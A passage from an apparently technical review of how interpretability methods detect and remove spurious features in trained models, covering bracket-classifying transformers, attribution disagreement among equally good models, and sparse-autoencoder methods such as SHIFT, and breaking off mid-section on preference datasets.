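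This argument can fail. A real network has millions or billions of unlabelled weights, so the developer relies on some method to explain it, and the explanation may be wrong. The explanation may also hold only for ordinary inputs, if the network processes unfamiliar ones differently. *Position* (2026) warns that researchers who check explanations only on the data that produced them can create an "illusion of understanding". Even a correct explanation is of little use if nobody recognises the feature as spurious. For example, a developer who learns that a skin-cancer model responds to violet patches also needs to know that the patches are surgical ink and not a symptom.

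To test an explanation of a model fairly, researchers examine the model on ordinary data only, predict what it will do on new inputs, and then run it on those inputs.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Each model read a string of up to 40 brackets and labelled it valid or invalid.

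Two rules fitted all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, the closing brackets must also never outnumber the opening ones at any point along the string. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The rules are:

counting: o(n) = c(n)

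nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

| String | Opening minus closing brackets after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | valid | valid | training and held-out data |
| `())())` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | invalid | invalid | training and held-out data |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | valid | invalid | new data only |
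| `)(()()` | −1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | valid | invalid | new data only |

Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. After training, every model scored at least 99% on held-out strings. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 new strings that satisfied only the counting rule. A model classifies all of these strings as valid if it follows the counting rule and as invalid if it follows the nesting rule.

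The models fell into three clusters. One followed the counting rule, and another mostly followed the nesting rule. The third, with 18 models, classified a string as valid if its first symbol was an opening bracket. That heuristic rejects about 55% of the new strings. The share is above half because the new data exclude properly nested strings, which all start with an opening bracket.

The third cluster shows that a model can process unfamiliar inputs differently from ordinary ones. On ordinary strings, the first-symbol heuristic would accept half of the invalid ones, so models that scored 99% cannot have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on ordinary strings but not on new ones. Other one-layer models also appeared to go through a stage of using it, judging by versions saved during training.

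The number of layers strongly affected which rule a model learned. None of the 90 one-layer models learned to nest, and 61 of them accepted every new string. Two-layer models tended towards nesting, and three-layer models varied the most. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, made counting more common in one-layer and three-layer models but nesting more common in two-layer ones. All 18 first-symbol models had one layer and no weight decay. The rule that is simplest for a network therefore seems to depend on the network and its training settings as well as on the data.

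Chance also mattered. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples shifted a model's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. The nesting cluster was rather loose. Only 28 of the 270 models rejected at least 90% of the new strings, and three of those rejected all of them.

### Attention heads that track nesting

Li and colleagues examined a model's attention heads to forecast which rule it would follow. These heads are unrelated to the output heads in the previous section. At each position in the input, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head takes more information from positions with larger weights. These models produce their label at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers looked at the attention weights there.

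Counting from the left in the string `())())`, closing brackets outnumber opening ones at the third, fifth and sixth symbols. These positions are violations of the nesting rule. A head tracks violations in a string if its weights on the violations are all higher, or all lower, than its weights on the other symbols. Weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.3, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.3 would meet this condition. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols.

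Nearly all of these heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads consistently give violations more weight, while sign-matching heads do so only when the last symbol is itself a violation and otherwise give the other symbols more weight. Of the models with a hierarchical head on ordinary strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both. No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer, which may explain why one-layer models never learned to nest.

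A model was predicted to follow the nesting rule if at least one of its heads was hierarchical on ordinary strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. Lacking such a head is weaker evidence that a model doesn't follow the rule, because 32% of the models that rejected more than half of the new strings had none.

Li and colleagues also compared three predictors of how held-out models would behave. The table gives each predictor's AUC for distinguishing nesting models from the others, where guessing would give 0.5.

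| Information used | Models with familiar settings | Models with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who had trained and stress-tested many similar models could use a model's training settings to predict which rule it had learned, without examining its internals. The internals were useful when the settings were new.

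None of these predictors does everything the original argument implied was possible. The researchers needed the nesting rule to define a hierarchical head, just as the designer of a stress test must have a feature in mind. The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, can be defined without the rule, but the researchers had to train the predictor that used them on models whose behaviour on the new strings they already knew.

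### The same test on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test with the question-formation task of Qin and colleagues, in which a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. They examined 79 models that had about 19 million weights each and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All 79 scored 100% on held-out sentences.

The predictive head in this task attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model begins the question. A head counted if it was in the first three of the six layers and gave that word more than 0.2 of its attention in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The published precision and recall imply that 45 of these 59 mostly followed the correct rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without one.

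A forecast based on the head would be right for 57 of the 79 models (72%), while assuming that every model follows the correct rule would be right for 53 (67%). The head contains information about the rule, but it improves this forecast only slightly.

This may be because the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every ordinary sentence in the training data, so a head that attends to it could be part of either rule. The bracket heads are more specific to one rule, since a model that only counts has no obvious need to single out violations.

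### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

These forecasts could be accurate even if the heads do not cause the behaviour. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues used ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a model to see what changes. They made every attention head in the bracket models spread its attention evenly, so no head could track violations.

If the heads implement the nesting rule, ablating them should make a model accept more of the new strings. Models with violation-detecting heads did accept more, but models with sign-matching heads accepted fewer, following the nesting rule more closely than before. Sign-matching heads had therefore predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though they made it follow the rule less closely. The results were the same when heads were ablated one at a time and when each head's attention was replaced with its average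 pattern.

This reversal appeared when the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. A developer with only ordinary data could not have told which heads would favour violations on new strings.

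In the question-formation models, ablating the predictive heads changed the average use of the correct rule by less than one percentage point, and held-out accuracy stayed at 100%. The models therefore did not need these heads to apply the correct rule or to maintain their held-out accuracy.

Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on new strings. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers. Hair colour can help predict the response even if it doesn't cause it.

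The effect of ablation on ordinary strings was also a poor guide to its effect on new ones. Held-out accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on the new strings often changed substantially. Across models, the two effects correlated at only 0.24. The models may contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. So a developer who removes a suspect component and sees no change in the held-out score cannot conclude that the component is unimportant.

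### Causal features as predictors of errors

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger support for causal explanations. The researchers mainly studied one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rather than comparing many, and predicted which of its individual answers would be wrong.

In one task that Huang and colleagues studied, a sentence names two people and then repeats one name, and the model must continue with the other. A model can solve this by working out whether the right name came first or second, then copying the name in that position. To find where the model stores the position, the researchers copied parts of its internal activity from one sentence into another. If the answer changes as it would under this method, that part of the activity stores the position.

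They then used this knowledge to predict whether the model's answers to unfamiliar sentences were correct, a method they call counterfactual simulation. For each one, they took the activity that should carry the position and inserted it into the model's processing of several familiar sentences. If the model then chose the names that the algorithm implies, they predicted that its original answer was correct.

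The table compares it with other methods on this task, giving each method's AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The shifted sentences used names from another language, which lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activity, whereas value probing measures how clearly that activity indicates either position.

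| Method | Ordinary sentences | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe on activity that carries the position | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Value probing | 0.804 | 0.611 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten shifted settings across five tasks. Its advantage was less consistent on ordinary inputs. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for example, it scored 0.785, while the model's own confidence scored 0.810. Value probing did worse than confidence in the table, even though it uses causal features, so using such features was not always enough.

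The method requires researchers to know at least part of the algorithm that the model uses. They also have to run the model on the new input, although they don't need the right answer. Developers can therefore use the method to flag a particular answer as suspect, but not to predict how the model will treat a whole class of inputs. None of the five tasks set a core feature against a spurious one.

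The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues show that part of a model can predict a rule without supporting it, while Huang and colleagues show that the parts a model uses to reach its answer are usually better predictors after the inputs change. They also found that some activity in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes it whether or not the final answer is right.

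Someone who forecasts how a model will generalise from an internal pattern that merely accompanies a rule is relying on something like a spurious feature. The pattern works for models trained in much the same way but may fail for others, which would fit the fall in the hierarchical heads' AUC from 0.85 to 0.73. A developer can still use such a pattern to choose among copies of one model if stress tests on a few of the copies confirm that it works. A developer who wants to alter the model needs causal evidence, because removing the sign-matching heads to weaken the nesting rule could strengthen it instead.

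### Forecasts that do not name a feature

Both studies depended on researchers who already had a rule or algorithm in mind. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tried to forecast how well image classifiers would cope with a new style of picture without naming any feature. They work with circuits, which are the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. For each class, such as dogs, they extract one circuit from each style in the training data, such as photographs and paintings. They then compare the circuits across styles:

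score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

A network gets a high score if it recognises dogs in much the same way in photographs and paintings, and differently from horses. Across 48 classifiers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style absent from training. Accuracy on held-out pictures in the familiar styles predicted accuracy on the new style less well, with a correlation of 0.73.

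These classifiers differed in architecture and training method, and ordinary accuracy already ranked them fairly well, so the result does not show that the score can separate copies with equal held-out accuracy. The method also needs training pictures in several styles. With only one, the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.5. A developer can use a low score as a sign that a network is fragile, but the score does not identify the shortcut.

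### Equally good models with different explanations

The main objection to relying on explanations is that equally good models can yield different ones, so an explanation may depend on which model the developer happened to train. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, measured this for models that explain a car's actions from the positions and movements of nearby objects. They trained 100 tree-based models that performed within 2% of one another, and 116 neural networks, of which they kept the 32 that performed within 5% of the best. For each scene, they used SHAP, a common attribution method, to rank just over 40 features by their importance to each model.

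Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, and is 1 if they are all identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.32 for the tree-based models and 0.07 for the networks, which correspond to average rank correlations between two models of about 0.31 and 0.04. The rankings for two equally good networks were therefore almost unrelated on average.

Agreement looked much better when Spieker and colleagues compared only which features the models ranked highest. Kappa, their measure of agreement, was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most influential features. But the version of kappa they cite assumes that, by chance, a feature is equally likely to count as important or unimportant. Under that assumption, models that each picked one top feature at random from 42 would score about 0.91, so these high values are weak evidence of agreement.

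Different explanations do not always mean that the models use different features. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, checked this on a house-price dataset and a wine-quality dataset. When two models' explanations had different top features, the researchers altered those features slightly and measured how much each model's output changed. If the explanations are right, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. With SHAP explanations, this did not hold in 76% of such cases for house prices and 66% for wine.

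This is close to the result for random explanations, so many of the differences probably came from the explanation method and not from the models. The top feature under SHAP also differed in only 10% to 12% of comparisons. With LIME, another attribution method, the 27 wine models almost always had the same top feature. Either that feature dominates or LIME hides differences between the models, and the experiment could not show which.

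### One model with many explanations

Even a single small network can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They tested every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

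Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for each inside the network. They found both, with 159 perfect matches between the algorithms' steps and groups of units. In every match, swapping internal activity between inputs had exactly the effect the algorithm implied. Since both algorithms passed this test, passing it does not show that an explanation is the only valid one. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of swap to locate causal features, so the same limit applies to their results. In further experiments, larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer.

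Srinivas gives a general reason for this in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*. Training rewards a network for its outputs, and many different internal structures can produce the same outputs. For example, one could scramble a layer's activity with a reversible transformation and have the next layer undo it. The scrambled layer might be unintelligible, but the network would behave exactly as before.

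Many of the differences between these explanations don't matter for finding out which feature a model relies on. The explanations of the XOR network propose different intermediate steps, but a developer who wants to know whether a model uses the background of a photograph doesn't need to know which logic gates it contains. In the two-feature example, any correct explanation of the model with weights (0.4, 0.6) must imply that it follows the spurious feature when the two disagree. If two explanations predict different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, and running the model on that input will show which.

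The more serious problem is that explanations can agree on all the ordinary data but give different predictions elsewhere. A developer who has tested them only on ordinary data cannot choose between them, for the same reason that a developer cannot use a held-out test to choose between near-optimal models.

### Fixing the concepts during training

One response is to build the terms of the explanation into the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts before training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights and calculates its score for each possible word as a sum:

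score = contributions of the concepts + remainder

A user can read off how much each concept contributed. All copies trained this way would use the same library, so their explanations would all use the same terms.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B and 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B. The models it was compared with used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the scores do not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. In separate experiments at smaller scales, Madsen and colleagues found that interpretability reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with the amount of computation.

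A fixed library does not determine which concepts a model will rely on. If it contained both features of the two-feature example, training could still end with any pair of weights that add up to 1, but the developer could now read the weights. A shortcut missing from the library would be harder to see, because it could affect the output through the remainder or through extra concepts that the model learns without human labels. A labelled concept can also be misleading, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

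### Explaining the model in use

Another response is that an explanation only has to be true of the model in use. If two copies rely on different features, their explanations should differ, and someone deciding whether to use one copy does not need an explanation that also fits the other. This answers the driving-scene result well, provided the explanations are correct.

The answer is inadequate when people use a model to draw conclusions about the world. A polygenic score may rely on a genetic variant that is only a proxy for the one that affects eye pressure, and even a perfectly accurate explanation of the score would name the proxy. Spieker and colleagues recommend asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction. Answering that requires explanations of many models or, for simple models, the complete lists that Rudin describes.

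Even when only one model matters, the developer needs evidence that the explanation is true of it. *Position* points out that some popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so plausibility is not enough. One check that takes little compute is to apply the same method to the network before training.

A stronger check is to use the explanation to predict the model's answers on inputs unlike those used to derive the explanation, and then run the model on them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls the detection of generalisation failures a "significant challenge" for current interpretability and discusses using analyses of a model's internals to generate targeted test cases. This gives up part of the original hope, because the developer again needs new data, but the explanation can suggest which data to collect. If it indicates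 that the cow and camel classifier relies on the ground, the developer can test that with a few photographs of cows on sand, even if nobody had previously suspected the ground.

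## How to find and remove an unwanted feature inside a model

A developer who doesn't know which shortcut to test for can search the network's internal features for unwanted ones. A feature here is a neuron, or a fixed combination of neurons, whose activity rises when some property is present in the input. The developer lists the features that most influence the network's decisions, shows a person what each one responds to, and has that person mark the ones the task doesn't call for. Researchers first did this on a large scale with image classifiers.

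### Core and spurious features in ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, had crowdworkers label neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. They used a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because people find the neurons of such networks easier to interpret. They calculated a neuron's importance for a class by multiplying its average activity on images the network assigned to that class by the weight linking the neuron to the class. They then selected the five most important neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron. For each pair, five workers looked at the images that activated the neuron most, along with heat maps of the regions that activated it. Singla and Feizi counted the neuron as spurious for that class if most of the workers said it responded to the background or to a separate object.

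The workers marked 160 of the 1,160 pairs as spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. They marked all five neurons as spurious for seat belts, miniskirts and space bars. These numbers do not give a rate for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi chose classes on which several models did especially well or badly.

To test whether ordinary networks use the same features, they added noise to the regions that the neurons responded to. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of their drake images, which came from ImageNet's training set. Adding noise to a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. But noisy water is itself unusual, so unaltered photographs would be a better test.

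Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used such photographs. They also replaced single neurons with combinations of neurons. The network has only 2,048 neurons in that layer for 1,000 classes, so one neuron may respond to quite different things in different classes. For each class, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the network's activity varies most among the training images of that class. The network's score for the class is then a sum:

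class score = constant + contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …

One component for the hummingbird class responds to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images.

For each component, Neuhaus and colleagues started with a plain grey image and changed it to increase the component's contribution. They kept the ten components per class whose resulting images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A researcher examined these images alongside real ones, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person checked the results, the team labelled 322 components in 233 classes as spurious.

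The researchers then collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, all showing the feature without the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. Several networks labelled empty feeders, and even feeders with bees on them, as hummingbirds, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. For the feeder feature, the test score (an AUC) is the probability that a network gives a photograph of a hummingbird a higher hummingbird score than a photograph of a feeder alone. ConvNeXt-L, a large image network, averaged 0.803 over the 100 features when trained only on the usual ImageNet data, and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version with many more classes. The researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of four reference networks had labelled it as the missing object, so these scores do not measure how often everyday photographs would cause such mistakes.

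Networks with very different designs shared these weaknesses, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the training set is the main cause. Retraining with a new seed would probably not help. Their correction needs no retraining at all, since it subtracts the spurious components whenever they raise the class score:

corrected score = class score − sum of the positive contributions of spurious components

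In the network where they had found the components, this raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. In other networks they had to find the closest matching directions, and the gains were smaller. For ConvNeXt-L, the average AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.819 and ImageNet accuracy did not change.

### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut

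Both studies used the network's activity to choose which images people saw, so nobody had to suspect bird feeders beforehand. Most explanation methods instead explain a prediction the user has chosen. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds. Attribution methods produce heat maps, concept activation methods measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, and training-point ranking methods list the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

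The researchers created the shortcuts themselves. For the task of estimating age from X-rays of children's hands, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. When they added the tag to other X-rays, the prediction changed to "pre-puberty" in more than 85% of cases, which confirmed that the network used the tag.

The heat maps highlighted the tag when the X-ray contained it, but a user who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to pick such an X-ray. For X-rays without the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of a network that used the tag with those of one that did not. The maps differed for three of the four attribution methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical. But a user normally has no second network to compare, and equally good networks often produce different explanations anyway.

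The heat maps also gave false positives. When the researchers gave a tagged X-ray to a network that did not use the tag, the heat maps still resembled those expected from a network that did, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. For another shortcut, a blurred background, the methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

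Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely do not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely recommend). The table gives the median rating of a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | No warning about shortcuts | Warning about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
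| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people less willing to recommend the classifier, but without a warning the median rating never fell below 3, which was neutral. Only people given both a warning and concept activation tended to reject the classifier. Concept activation can test for a shortcut only if someone has already named it.

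*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes one measure for all types of explanation method and suggests that some of them may detect unknown spurious correlations. A good score would not show whether a person would notice the problem, which is what the user study tested.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applies internal feature labelling to a language model. Its method, SHIFT, is meant for training data in which the core and spurious features always agree. Methods in "How to make training favour the intended feature" that need examples where the two disagree cannot be used on such data.

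Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It identified the profession correctly in 61.9% of cases, while its answers matched gender in 87.4%. For male nurses and female professors, it followed gender about three times out of four.

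To divide the model's activity into parts that a person could interpret, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the activity at one point in the model for one word. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁ · v₁ + f₂ · v₂ + …

Each unit i of the autoencoder has a fixed direction vᵢ and an activity fᵢ that depends on x, while b is a constant. Training reduces the following sum:

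size of the error in x + λ · (sum of the units' activities)

The second term keeps most units at zero for each word. The autoencoders had 64 times as many units as x has numbers, and the researchers did not specify what any unit should represent. Marks and colleagues call these units features, but a unit is useful here only if it corresponds to a recognisable property of the text.

SHIFT has four steps:

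1. Estimate how much setting each unit to zero would change the classifier's error on the training biographies, and keep the units with a large effect.
2. Have a person judge whether each of these units is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant units by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those units still ablated.

Testing every unit separately would take too many runs of the model, so the researchers estimated the effects. They measured how steeply the error changed at ten points as a unit's activity went from its actual value to zero:

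effect of unit i ≈ average slope of the error · (0 − fᵢ)

They then added up the effects over all the words in each biography and averaged the totals over biographies. This left 67 units. The ranking alone could not separate gender units from profession units, because both predicted the training labels and removing either could raise the error.

For each of the 67 units, the researchers looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. One unit responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". In all, they judged 55 units irrelevant and kept 12.

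The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test. An entry near 50 in the gender column means the classifier's answers are almost unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Restricted to 20 chosen concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
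| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Retraining worked even though it used the same male professors and female nurses that had produced the original shortcut. The ablation had removed most of the information about gender from the activity the classifier received, so profession was the main thing left to learn. Retraining could have failed if enough traces of gender had remained. In the kidney-injury model described earlier, for example, researchers could still recover the time of day after deleting it from the inputs.

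### What the person contributed

The training labels were consistent with both profession and gender, so choosing which units to remove depended on a person knowing that the label meant profession. Someone who wanted a gender classifier could have used the same list of 67 units and removed the ones about nursing and academia instead.

Marks and colleagues compared this judgement with an automatic choice. They used the balanced data to find the 55 units that most affected how well the classifier predicted gender, then ablated them. Average accuracy on profession was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for the units that people had chosen without the balanced data. This shows that the human judgements were informative, but not that they are better than labels in general, since a developer with the balanced data could train on it and reach 91.9%.

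The classifier restricted to 20 concepts is a more useful comparison, because it also needs no balanced data. A person lists words related to the intended task, such as "hospital", "patient", "university" and "tenure", and the classifier receives only a measure of how similar each biography is to each word. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, so describing the intended feature in advance achieved much of the improvement without an autoencoder. SHIFT did better and did not require such a list, but a developer with a simple task might reasonably try the list first.

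Individual neurons did not work as a substitute for autoencoder units. Machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety rated how interpretable the most influential ones were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 36.0 for neurons and 81.5 for autoencoder units. Other people might have given different ratings, but the gap is large. One neuron responded at the beginnings and ends of sentences and also to any word in a sentence that contained capitals or numbers. Marks and colleagues could not tell whether a neuron like this one helped with gender or profession, and they gave up trying to run SHIFT on neurons.

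Neurons also separated gender and profession poorly. When the researchers used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons for ablation, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%, and the classifier's answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time. Even someone who could interpret every neuron would therefore have had trouble removing gender without losing information about profession.

### Less obvious features and larger models

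Gender was an easy spurious feature to recognise because many of the 67 units responded to pronouns or first names, which obviously do not determine whether someone is a nurse. A unit that responded to surgical ink, as in the skin-cancer example, would be harder to judge.

The model was also very small, and the researchers changed only a linear classifier on top of it. Applying SHIFT to another model requires autoencoders for that model, which take a lot of compute to train. Autoencoders also miss part of a model's activity. In Pythia-70M, the missed part accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, and a person cannot inspect a shortcut that lies there. Marks and colleagues also needed balanced test data to know that worst-group accuracy had reached 89.0%. A developer without such data could carry out every step of SHIFT but would not know how well it had worked.

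### An automated test of autoencoders

Researchers have since turned SHIFT into an automated test that measures how well an autoencoder separates two features. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes it under the name "spurious correlation removal". Instead of asking a person, it trains a second classifier to predict the spurious feature and ablates the units that contribute most to that prediction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives the settings: the test uses two datasets and removes between 2 and 500 units, with 10 as the standard number. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

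score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, the human judgements in the original study would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the automated version on the same language model with four pairs of professions and got far lower scores, from 0.003 to 0.066. The highest score was for professors and nurses.

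The two experiments differed in other ways, so the gap does not mean that people are 13 times better than the automatic procedure. Gadgil and colleagues used autoencoders for a single layer, trained them on about a twentieth as much text and ablated 20 units, whereas Marks and colleagues used them for every layer and ablated 55. If information about gender is stored in many places in the model, removing a few copies from one layer will leave most of it. Gadgil and colleagues found a similar effect when they combined eight autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. The combination scored worse than a single large autoencoder on all four pairs, perhaps because it contained more than 20 similar units for gender.

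The automated test also omits the step that made SHIFT attractive, in which a person reads a list of units and notices the unwanted feature. The test needs labels for that feature to choose the units, so someone must already know what it is. A high score shows that the autoencoder has isolated gender in a few units, but not that a person reading the list would have noticed a problem with gender.

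### Autoencoders that fit equally well and differ

Sparse autoencoders are trained models, and they are underspecified too. Researchers commonly evaluate one by replacing the language model's activity with the autoencoder's approximation and measuring how much worse the language model then predicts text. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that autoencoders with similar results on this measure differed considerably on other tests. Those trained directly to preserve the language model's predictions did notably worse at removing spurious correlations.

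In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activity from features they had chosen, so they could check whether autoencoders learned those features. One type of autoencoder improved its approximation of the activity by exploiting noise, without learning the true features. They also argue that existing tests on language models are too noisy to show which designs are better, so small differences in scores for spurious correlation removal should be given little weight.

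Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same activity also learn partly different features when only the random seed changes. To measure this, Gadgil and colleagues matched each unit's direction in one autoencoder with the most similar direction in the other training runs, then averaged the similarities. An average of 1 would mean that every direction reappeared exactly. For their large autoencoders, the average was between 0.20 and 0.37, depending on the language model. Combining eight smaller autoencoders raised it to between 0.58 and 0.75.

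Someone who repeated SHIFT with a new autoencoder would therefore probably have a different list of units to judge. If both lists covered the shortcut, removing gender through either one could produce much the same classifier. The classifiers could differ more if a shortcut appeared as a clear unit in one autoencoder but was scattered over many units, or missing, in the other. A developer can check for this by repeating the procedure with several autoencoders and comparing the corrected classifiers on inputs where they might disagree.

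Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, reduced the instability by changing the autoencoder. Each unit has one set of weights that detects its feature and another that writes it back into the approximation, and ordinary training can let the two diverge. Brzozowski and Chung forced the inner product of the two sets to equal 1 for every unit. Autoencoders trained this way agreed more across seeds. They were also better at removing spurious correlations on a model with 160 million weights. On a model with 2 billion, ordinary autoencoders did slightly better when few units were active at a time, and the new ones did better otherwise.

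### Negative results on practical use

Doubts about the practical value of sparse autoencoders grew in 2025. That March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on autoencoder units were worse than ordinary linear classifiers at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and it gave autoencoder research a lower priority. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat poor classification as a known weakness of autoencoders, and they reproduced it in their artificial data.

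These results are strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect something for which a developer already has labelled examples. A linear classifier fitted to the model's activity takes less compute and usually works better. The results are weaker evidence against SHIFT, because it is meant to show a person features that nobody has labelled. Autoencoders are therefore best justified as a way to suggest what to look for, with another test to confirm the suggestion.

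### What a preference dataset teaches

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used autoencoders in this way on a much larger model, and applied them to the training data before the model was trained on it. Developers often shape a language model's behaviour with preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen response and a rejected one. Training makes the model more likely to respond like the chosen examples, so it can learn any property that is more common in them, whether or not the dataset's creators intended it.

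Bhalla and colleagues studied Dolci, a public preference dataset, with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They ran an autoencoder on every response and grouped units that tended to be active together, since one behaviour may involve many units. They also grouped examples by the topics of their responses. For each combination, they calculated

difference = average preference for the units inside the group of examples − average preference outside it

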